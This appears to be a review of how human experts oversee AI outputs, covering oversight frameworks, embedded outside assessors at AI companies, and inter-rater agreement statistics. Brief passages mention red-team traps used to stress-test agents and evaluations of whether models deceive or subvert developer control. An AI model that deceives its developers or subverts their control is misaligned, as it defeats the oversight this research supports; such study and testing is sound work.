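| Escalation of uncertain cases | Cases below a confidence threshold | Claims analysts at an insurer | Time for the hard cases | Confident errors |
| Two independent reviewers | The same output, twice | Two physicians judging referrals | Double the time, plus discussion | Each reviewer relies on the other |
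| Random sampling | A few outputs chosen by chance | 200 of 10,000 letters | Set by the sample size | Rare, serious errors escape |
| Periodic review of aggregate behaviour | Totals and trends | VAMOS | Building and staffing the system | Averages hide a failing group |

### How the arrangements fit together

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the framework by Gaube and colleagues, describes how several arrangements can work on one system. It separates the work itself (the "task layer") from the people, software and rules used to oversee it (the "oversight layer"). In one example, an AI tool checks CT scans of the head for bleeding. It highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency doctor considers this output when reading the scan. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift.

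Everyone in the oversight layer repeats the same four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Suppose the tool misses a haemorrhage. The radiologist notices it on the scan, judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override the tool and corrects the report. The safety officer sees on a dashboard that such misses are becoming more common and assesses the risk to other patients. A governance committee might then restrict the tool to certain kinds of patient, or the clinical lead might suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. Any of these interventions changes how the hospital uses the tool, so monitoring has to start again.

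The radiologist's correction is real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs. The officer and the committee carry out systemic oversight, using data from days or weeks to prevent future harm. The framework's third layer, compliance oversight, enforces regulations and contracts.

The division is useful because few people can act in every layer. A radiologist can correct a report but can't retrain the model, and the developer who can retrain it may never hear about the report. Under the framework, overseers therefore pass warnings from one layer to another, and one person can fill several roles. For example, a radiologist who overrides an output and tells the developer about the fault is working in the real-time layer and informing the systemic one.

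The framework also helps locate weak points. The overseer can monitor effectively only if the relevant information reaches her and she notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene effectively, she needs the skill and authority to act, and a practical option. Training the safety officer to read the dashboard better won't help if it leaves out missed haemorrhages. Adding them won't help either unless she is allowed to suspend the tool.

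Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This exposed unclear responsibilities, such as those of the two overseers in hiring. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, but filling in a template doesn't measure whether it does. They also concede that the real-time oversight they focus on may be impossible for systems in which many AI agents interact.

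### What organisations do in practice

Jorgensen and colleagues created Fabric, a repository that records how organisations oversee AI already in use. Over five months, the researchers sent more than 80 invitations through personal networks, partner organisations and Slack channels, and asked participants to suggest others. They interviewed people who develop, deploy or maintain AI systems, for about 45 minutes each. In most interviews, one researcher asked questions while another drew a flowchart of how the system worked, which the practitioner corrected during the session. The practitioner later reviewed a written summary.

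The result was 20 deployments, which the researchers sorted by what a person can do to the final output:

| Level of human oversight | Deployments | Who determines the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 4 | The AI |
| Conditionally autonomous | 4 | The AI, unless a check sends the case to a person |
| Human-approved | 5 | A person who accepts or rejects the output, or changes the input and tries again |
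| Human-led with AI assistance | 7 | A person who may use the output in a larger piece of work |

In 12 of the 20 deployments, a person always makes the final decision, but that person isn't always an expert. For example, the human-led group includes a local government chatbot that helps residents find information. It is placed at the highest level of human oversight because residents can ignore its answers, but an official may never see those answers. Counting the deployments at the upper levels therefore isn't enough to tell how common expert review is.

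A system can also have a reviewer at the wrong step. One autonomous system in the repository assesses people over 65 from a video of them exercising. One AI model turns the video into an animated skeleton, and a physiotherapist checks that the animation is good enough. A second model then produces a risk report, which no one checks before it goes to the user.

The researchers also recorded the rules that surround each system, which they call institutional oversight. They rank these from a developer's ad-hoc choices, through an organisation's best practices and formal policies, to industry standards and regulation. The most common combination was a human-led system subject to regulation. All four autonomous systems were also subject to regulation, so the systems with the least human review had the strictest rules. The rules may make up for the missing reviewer, or these systems may just operate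 in heavily regulated fields such as health care.

The findings on conditionally autonomous systems are harder to use because the paper describes these systems inconsistently. It states that all of them except the insurer's rely on ad-hoc practice, but elsewhere it lists only one of the four as having nothing stricter and says another has an organisational policy. With so few cases, this difference changes the pattern.

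Most of the practitioners couldn't name any best-practice guidelines for governing AI, although they could name regulations or standards in their own field. Many organisations had also bought their systems from outside suppliers, which gave them less control over how the systems worked and could make failures harder to trace. Fabric can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers recruited mostly through people they knew. Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't show which arrangements prevent harm.

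### Experts who design the tests

Experts can also do their work before the AI produces any output. *ProofAgent Harness* calls this "Human-on-the-Bridge" and applies it to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as databases and email. Reading every transcript from every version of an agent would take too long, so the expert sets up a test that software can run repeatedly.

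To test an agent that sorts patients by urgency, a medical expert would describe the setting, say what the test should find out, decide which qualities matter most and set the scoring rules. The testing software has a library of traps, such as a user who invents a policy to justify an unsafe request. The expert can add others that someone outside medicine wouldn't think of.

The software then holds long conversations with the agent, tries the traps and records everything. Several LLM judges (language models that score another system's outputs) assess the record from different perspectives that the expert helped define. If the judges disagree too much, they vote again. The final report links each judgement to the moment in the conversation that prompted it, so a developer can see where the agent went wrong.

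Each test takes little expert time, and the developer can repeat it whenever the agent changes. This is especially useful for model updates, because the developer can run the old traps on a new version before any customer uses it. The researchers tried the software on agents for customer support, medical triage, privacy and coding, and found that strong agents tended to fail in a few specific ways.

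The weakness of expert-designed tests is that the expert has to anticipate the failure. A clinician who overrides a recommendation only needs to recognise that it is wrong for the patient in front of her, whereas a test designer has to imagine the patient first. The designer may also not find out that an LLM judge has misapplied one of her rules unless she reads some of the transcripts.

### Outside experts inside AI companies

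The arrangements so far mostly involve people who use an AI system or work for an organisation that does. In late 2026, two leading AI developers began placing outside specialists in their offices. Their expertise is in AI rather than medicine or lending, and they examine how a company trains, tests and monitors its models, as well as what the models produce.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside assessors have the same access as a company's own risk staff, work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The paper's reason is that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, but some risks depend on how a company uses and controls its models internally.

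Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. It announced the arrangement in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

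OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add details.

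| Assessor | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own tests missed | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
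| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring, for six people over four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with their unedited reasoning, and selected internal tests, for six weeks | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Editorial control, but redactions on request and nothing about internal-only models |
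| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals | Monitoring and debugging of training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The main difference is who decides what the assessors may see. OpenAI gives its assessors access to what their assessment needs. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to something broader. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

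Apollo Research's conversations with OpenAI's staff are also more restricted than an employee's would be. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

The restriction on Transluce matters more for public oversight. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. Doctors, programmers and millions of other users may notice faults in a released model, but an internal model has no outside users, so assessors are among the few outsiders who could report on it. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps only if the committee acts on them.

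Greater access doesn't guarantee a fuller public account either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. METR could list the important evidence it was and wasn't allowed to discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to take much of the argument on trust.

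The timing of publication also gives companies some influence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But if the finding is about how the company trains its models, a long delay could mean the public learns of the problem only after the next model is out.

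### Which records can show patterns

An analyst studying override patterns needs to know what reviewers accepted as well as what they rejected. When reviewers must approve or reject every output, the record includes both. Acceptances are weaker evidence than rejections because some come from habit, but the analyst can still calculate an override rate and compare it between kinds of case. Adding a second, blind reviewer for some cases would also measure their difficulty, which an override rate does not.

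Monitoring leaves a much less detailed record. It shows when the overseer stepped in, but an hour without an intervention could mean that she was satisfied or that she wasn't watching. Aggregate review may pick up a change that no individual reviewer would notice, but a falling accuracy figure doesn't include an expert's reasons or what she would have done instead. Human-on-the-Bridge produces detailed records of tests, but the tests may not resemble what happens with real patients or customers.

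Escalation is the most misleading, because the reviewed cases are unrepresentative, as they were on the triage phone line. Suppose people review a share $r$ of outputs and correctly find that a fraction $e$ of those are wrong. The error rate $E$ across all outputs could then be anywhere in the range

$$re \;\le\; E \;\le\; re + (1-r)$$

because the unseen outputs might all be right or all be wrong. If an insurer's analysts see 30% of the AI's decisions and find 20% of those wrong, the overall error rate could be as low as 6% or as high as 76%. Nobody would expect the extremes, but more escalated cases of the same kind can't rule them out.

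If the analysts also reviewed a few hundred randomly chosen claims that the AI had settled alone, that range would narrow considerably. The insurer would then need to record why each claim reached an analyst, because an override rate that mixes uncertain claims with randomly chosen ones doesn't describe either group.

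## Do experts agree with one another, and how can agreement be improved?

Experts who review AI outputs mostly agree about the clearly good and clearly bad ones but disagree about many of the rest. This makes overrides harder to interpret. If a doctor rejects a recommendation that a colleague would have accepted, the override reflects the doctor's own judgment as much as the quality of the recommendation.

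### Why experts disagree

Two experts may disagree because one made a mistake, because the standard is vague, or because they hold different but defensible professional opinions. Suppose an AI drafts a letter for a patient going home after chest pain. One doctor approves it, and another rejects it because she sees no advice on when to seek emergency care. If she overlooked the advice on the second page, a colleague can show it to her. If the hospital only asked them to check that letters are "complete", they may have understood the word differently, and the hospital needs to define it. They may also agree on the facts and the rules but differ on whether a long list of warnings protects an anxious patient or just frightens him.

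In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend deciding for each criterion what disagreement would mean. A clinical note either contains an emergency instruction or it doesn't, so disagreement about that signals an error that someone should resolve. But competent clinicians can differ on whether a note is complete enough, so that disagreement is information worth keeping.

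Experts can seem to disagree when they are interpreting a vague standard differently. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes two scientists who assessed a reviewer's criticism of an astronomy paper. One judged the criticism incorrect because the reviewer had the wrong formula in mind, while the other gave credit for the broader concern behind it. They may have agreed about the astronomy and differed only on whether "correct" applied to the detail or to the broader concern.

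Disagreement among psychiatrists is more likely to reflect real differences of opinion. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health, and the reliability of their ratings was between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is perfect. The researchers call this "principled disagreement" about what an AI should do in such conversations. That is plausible, but each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know how often they would have rated the same response differently a second time.

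Forcing experts to reach a consensus hides their disagreements. For example, two psychiatrists might want a chatbot to give a crisis number as soon as someone mentions despair, while a third wants it to ask what the person means first. If they settle every case by majority vote, each reply that asks first will be recorded as unsafe. A developer who reads the record will see a rule but not the two-to-one split behind it, and another three psychiatrists might have produced the opposite rule. Averaging also hides disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 become a 3, which neither expert gave.

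Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a case in which the choice of experts affected how accurate an AI appeared. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three urologists agreed little on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two experts give the same verdict. Two experts who accept nearly everything will score highly on it even if they never read the outputs, so researchers often report chance-corrected agreement as well, usually as Cohen's kappa:

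$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\,p_{Bk}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $p_{Ak}$ and $p_{Bk}$ are the shares of cases that experts A and B put in category $k$.

Suppose two experts review 100 outputs. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and they split on the remaining 10, with each rejecting five that the other accepts. Each expert therefore accepts 90% of the outputs. By chance, both would accept $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ and both would reject $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$, so $p_e$ is 0.82 and

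$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

If they had instead accepted 45 together and rejected 45 together, each would accept half the outputs, and $p_e$ would be only 0.50.

| | Mostly acceptable outputs | Evenly mixed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 85 | 45 |
| Both reject | 5 | 45 |
| Split | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
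| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The lower kappa is a useful warning for analysts who study override patterns, although some researchers treat it as a statistical quirk because the experts disagree on ten outputs in both sets. Overrides are rejections, and the experts agree less about rejections when most outputs are acceptable. In that set, each expert rejects ten outputs but only five of these are the same, so a colleague would confirm just half of one expert's rejections. In the evenly mixed set, a colleague would confirm 90%.

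Kappa becomes erratic when nearly every case gets the same rating. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored an AI's analysis of 28 issues from court judgments and gave high marks almost throughout. The researchers relied mainly on Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one rating dominates. It never fell below 0.93. This shows that both annotators liked the AI's work, but the sample contained too little bad work to show whether they would have spotted the same faults.

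Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which suits accept-or-reject decisions but not graded scores. Tempest-Walters's alignment score, for example, can be high, medium or low, and confusing high with low is worse than confusing high with medium. Weighted kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the share of cases that one expert scores $i$ and the other $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. If low is 0, medium is 1 and high is 2, a disagreement between high and low counts four times as much as one between neighbouring scores. Squaring the distance is a common choice, but other weights would give a different result.

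Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of experts, even if some of them skipped some cases, and with either categories or numbers:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the mostly acceptable outputs above, alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Agreement between the same two experts can vary widely from task to task. In *MedTutor* (2026), two radiologists rated AI-written teaching material, and their alpha was 0.661 for one model's textbook summaries but 0.048 for multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that the questions needed more detailed scoring guidelines.

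For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). One common version is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{experts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in experts' scores that comes from differences between the outputs. The rest comes from some experts being stricter than others and from other sources, such as an expert's particular reaction to one output. If all the outputs are about equally good, the ICC will be low even when the experts' scores are close together.

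An estimated intraclass correlation (ICC) can fall below zero when scores for the same output differ as much as scores for different outputs. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated health summaries based on data from wearable devices, and their ICC on whether a summary was "justifiable" was −0.088. The researchers attributed this to physicians' personal thresholds, but a vague word would have the same effect.

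### How much experts agree about AI outputs

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests medical chatbots against criteria written with physicians' help. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether responses met those criteria. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and most were judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

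Agreement on the other 77.5% sounds respectable, but the physicians' verdict was a pass 77% of the time. Two physicians who passed responses at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, which puts chance-corrected agreement a little under 0.4. (OpenAI's original analysis gave agreement of 55% to 75%, apparently using a score that gives passes and fails equal weight.)

Differences in how strict physicians were accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing the harshest graders would have done very little to improve agreement.

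In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, but on only 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, about the same as for cases with no uncertainty (13.2%). The labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so differences of medical opinion could still be a common cause. Inconsistent judgement by individual physicians could also account for much of the disagreement, but the study couldn't measure this because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

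Professionals outside medicine don't do obviously better. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, another OpenAI benchmark, tested AI models on work from 44 occupations. For the 220 tasks they published, graders from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work by AI models and human professionals, and usually spent over an hour on each comparison. A grader's score $H$ was 1 if she preferred the AI's work, 0 if she preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders was the average of

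$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so a tie against a preference counted as half an agreement. The result was 70.8%.

Patwardhan and colleagues thought kappa and alpha less suitable because the study's scores are ordered, although weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered scores. On their own measure, two graders who chose at random, with the same frequency for each score, would agree at least half the time. Agreement corrected for chance therefore can't be much above 0.42, which is close to the HealthBench physicians' level.

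Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work graders could more easily tell from a professional's. Expert review may therefore become less reliable as AI improves. Agreement also depends on the cases, so a researcher who picks easy ones can report high agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject-matter experts agreed with one another 93% of the time when labelling texts that language models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on those the models labelled differently.

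Agreement rose after experts revised their categories in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The paper sorts the failures of systems in which several AI agents work together into 14 kinds, a classification called MAST. Three experts independently labelled five logs from such systems, each typically more than 15,000 lines long, and their agreement (kappa) was just 0.24. They then rewrote, split, merged and deleted categories until they could agree on those five logs. Their kappa was 0.92 on five new logs and 0.84 on another five.

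This is good evidence that clearer definitions helped, because agreement was measured on new logs. The headline figure of 0.88 somewhat overstates the result, though. Cemri and colleagues describe it as agreement on 15 logs, but it is the average of the last two rounds, which covered ten. The three experts had also written the definitions together, and newcomers who had only the text might not agree as closely. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a later study of failures in groups of agents, four experts reached a kappa of only 0.398 on whether the agents' statements were properly grounded.

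Other studies cover a wider range of judgements. In one, physicians judged whether AI answers to exam-style questions were correct (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, 2026). In another, physicians compared AI answers to questions that other physicians had asked at work (Feng, Patel and colleagues, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 2026). Finance experts graded financial models built by AI agents (*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, 2026). Two smaller exercises covered how medical AI handles uncertainty (*Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, 2026) and chatbots' emotional support (*What Users Cannot See*, 2026).

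| Study | Experts | Cases | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* | 3 finance experts | 460 | 89.4% | 0.85 |
| Philipp and colleagues | 10 physicians | 200 questions, with five answers each | 84.1% | 0.61 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | 2 experts | 60 | – | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* | 2 clinicians | 50 | – | 0.47 |
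| Feng and colleagues | 149 physicians | 1,156 comparisons | 74% to 77% | 0.09 to 0.38 (weighted) |

Experts agreed most when they had something definite to check against. The finance experts used detailed rubrics, and the physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study could see a reference answer. Any two of those physicians still disagreed on about one verdict in six. They agreed far less about how difficult each question was (alpha = 0.208), so asking reviewers to rate difficulty is a poor way to find the hard cases.

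Feng and colleagues describe their kappas as "moderate to high", which is generous. On a widely used scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is only "fair", and the physicians' kappa of 0.09 on whether answers were easy to verify is barely above chance. The kappas are also based only on comparisons that more than one physician judged, of which there were fewer than 1,156. The ranking of the AI tools could still be sound, because random disagreements tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Bias would not cancel out, and the survey could have introduced it because it was sent out by OpenEvidence, whose tool ranked first.

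Results from the small exercises need even more caution. In *What Users Cannot See*, the lowest kappa was 0.40, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so the two experts may have agreed barely more than they would by chance. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* attributes its kappa of 0.47 partly to one verdict being very common. Yet a version of Gwet's measure, which is less sensitive to that imbalance, gave only 0.50, so most of the disagreement was probably real.

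### How to improve agreement

The hospital with the AI-drafted letters could start with an anchored rubric, which describes each score in terms a reviewer can observe. Reviewers might check whether a letter lists every new medicine, gives the date of the next appointment and names the symptoms that need emergency care, rather than judge whether it is complete. Sample letters would show the boundaries between scores.

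Breaking a judgement into parts improves expert agreement on some questions more than others. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts assessed AI answers either as a whole or one point at a time. Assessing points separately improved their agreement on correctness by 11%, but made little difference to their agreement on relevance, which is more subjective.

Rubrics also take work to write. *BankerToolBench* (2026) asked committees of investment bankers to grade one another's work and AI-generated work. Different bankers pointed out different flaws in the same documents, and the committees struggled to agree on criteria. The final rubrics each had more than 100 criteria. A long rubric makes reviewers look for the same flaws, but it slows each review.

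Next, the reviewers need training cases. Each reviewer scores the same few letters alone, then they compare and explain their scores. If they have read a criterion in different ways, the hospital rewrites it. The reviewers then score a fresh set, as Cemri and colleagues' experts did, because agreement on letters they have already discussed proves little. Training doesn't always produce strong agreement. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legal experts attended a session on the EU's AI Act before judging whether technical documents complied with it. Three experts read each excerpt, and their alpha was 0.651, which the researchers considered too low for strong conclusions.

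When the real reviews begin, the experts should score independently before discussing the cases. If a senior consultant speaks first, junior doctors may drop their objections, and the hospital will record the consultant's opinion as if three doctors had reached it independently. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that clinicians whose ratings will be used to check an AI's scores shouldn't see those scores beforehand. They also recommend choosing the method for resolving disagreements in advance and keeping everyone's original ratings.

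The usual way to resolve disagreement is adjudication, in which another expert decides the disputed cases. Philipp and colleagues used it for 3,600 further questions, with two physicians per question. When the two reached no majority verdict on an answer, an additional physician rated it, which resolved 2,537 of 2,770 such answers (91.6%). A third vote breaks almost any tie between "correct" and "incorrect", so this rate is less impressive than it sounds.

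An adjudicator is most useful when she can see the evidence and both reviewers' reasons, because she can then find what a reviewer missed, such as the second page of a document. If the reviewers hold different but defensible opinions, she only adds her own, and the record should still show their disagreement. She should also check a random sample of the cases on which they agreed, since both may have made the same error.

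The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, lets experts influence one another without meeting. Each expert scores the cases privately and gives reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the scores and reasons, and the experts score again. They repeat this until the scores stop changing much or they reach a preset limit. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to ignore a colleague's seniority and to change their minds. Experts may still move towards the middle because they dislike being outliers, so the facilitator should report the average, the spread of the final scores, and the reasons of those who held out.

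The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives better-performing experts more influence over estimates of uncertain quantities, such as how many of next year's patients will return to hospital within a month. The experts first answer "seed" questions, such as what the figures were in earlier years, to which the organisers know the answers but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

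If she judges her own uncertainty well, 5% of the true answers will fall below her low values, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above. Cooke's calibration score compares these expected shares $p_i$ with the actual shares $s_i$ over $N$ questions:

$$C = P\!\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

$C$ is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With 20 questions, an expert whose answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 in the four ranges scores 1. An overconfident expert whose answers fall 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies $C$ by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't gain influence by giving uselessly wide ones. The method also ignores experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. The overconfident expert would have almost no influence, however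 senior she was.

A hospital could adapt the idea to accept-or-reject decisions by giving more weight to reviewers who do well on cases with known answers. It would need enough cases that resemble the real work to tell skill from luck. Weighting doesn't help with the anxious patient and his list of warnings, because no answer key can settle how much reassurance he should get.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

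Averaging several experts' scores makes the result more reliable because their individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability $R_k$ of the average of $k$ experts when a single expert's reliability is $r$:

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0.50, three experts reach

$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.50}{1 + 2 \times 0.50} = 0.75$$

Five would reach 0.83 and ten would reach 0.91, so each extra expert adds less than the one before.

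The formula can also estimate the reliability of a single rater when a study reports only the reliability of an average. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated treatment plans, and the ICC of their averaged scores ranged from 0.748 to 0.940. The researchers conclude that the ratings were highly reliable overall, but an ICC of 0.748 for the average of five experts implies only about 0.37 for one. A clinic that used the same rubric with a single reviewer would get much noisier scores than the published figures suggest.

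Averages also complicate comparisons with AI. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine, the average kappa was 0.71, higher than the 0.61 between pairs of physicians, because a consensus is less noisy than one person's judgment. An AI that agrees with a panel's consensus only as well as two physicians agree with each other therefore agrees with it less than a typical panel member does.

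Shared bias defeats averaging. Suppose all the reviewers trained at the same hospital and learned a dosing rule that is now out of date, so they mark down letters that give the new dose. Say that 30% of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects the letters' true quality, 20% reflects the shared bias and 50% is individual error. The reviewers' scores correlate at 0.50, because they share both the true quality and the bias, and the Spearman–Brown formula still promises 0.75 for three of them. But averaging shrinks only the individual error, so the share of variation that reflects true quality is

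$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50/3} = 0.45$$

Even with a thousand reviewers, it would never rise above 0.60. If the reviewers all scored every letter one point too high, the formula would not detect the error, because a constant error doesn't affect correlations. The remedy in both cases is to bring in reviewers with different training.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which another expert, or the same expert on another day, would give the same score. Validity is the extent to which the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Low reliability limits validity, since the correlation between true quality and a score with a reliability of 0.50 can't exceed $\sqrt{0.50}$, or about 0.71. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because experts can agree on a wrong answer, as did the doctors who insisted that pellagra was infectious.

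Efforts to raise agreement can reduce validity. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that rubrics can narrow during development towards whatever reviewers can label consistently. If the hospital's reviewers keep disagreeing about whether a letter would make sense to a frightened patient, the easiest way to improve their kappa is to delete that question. They would then agree almost perfectly about medicines and appointment dates, but nobody would be checking whether patients could understand the letter. Automated scoring can have a similar problem. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics brought LLM judges closer to one another but no closer to human raters.

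The hospital therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from its reviewers. It could call a random sample of patients a few days after they go home and ask what they would do if the chest pain came back. If many of them don't know, the letters are failing, even if the reviewers agree that they are fine.

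## Has the AI epidemiology proposal been shown to work?

The proposal has not yet been shown to work. It rests on three small demonstrations, and the best of them shows mainly that a language model tends to give the same output the same score twice. Nobody has tested whether those scores predict which outputs experts override at work or which outputs lead to harm.

Tempest-Walters has become more careful about claiming that the proposal works. In the first version of his paper, from December 2025, he reported "feasibility confirmed". He calls the version accepted for publication in July 2026 a concept paper and leaves claims about large populations of AI outputs to future research.

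His system summarises each interaction in eight fields: the expert's request, the AI's conclusion, its justification, ratings of risk level, alignment and accuracy, whether the expert overrode the output, and the corrective option. The published version renames the alignment and accuracy ratings policy alignment and evidential alignment. For the proposal to work, the summaries must keep what matters, and the ratings must be correct and predict overrides and bad outcomes.

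### Three eye patients

For the first demonstration, Tempest-Walters gave GPT-5 three ophthalmology cases: a 24-year-old man with a scratched cornea, a 54-year-old woman with a narrowed drainage angle in her eyes, and a 12-year-old child with a sudden squint. He simulated his system with NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from documents the user uploads. NotebookLM summarised and rated GPT-5's answers, and a consultant ophthalmologist marked each summary and rating as right or wrong.

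The paper reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.89 for the ratings, which would normally mean good reliability. But 0.89 is just eight agreements out of nine. The other "ICCs" are also plain fractions:

| Rating | The system's ratings | Consultant agreed | Reported "ICC" | Actual ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk level | Low, medium, high | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | High, high, high | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | Undefined |
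| Alignment | High, high, high | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| All ratings | – | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | – |

The last column treats each agreement as if the consultant had given the same rating. An ICC can't be calculated for accuracy because it requires variation and every rating was high. For alignment, the only variation comes from the disagreement, so the ICC is zero whether the consultant would have chosen medium or low.

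The ICC for risk level is 1.0, but three cases are too few to establish much. Someone who agreed with the system only 60% of the time in the long run would still agree on three cases in a row about one time in five. The consultant also reviewed the system's existing ratings rather than rating the answers blind.

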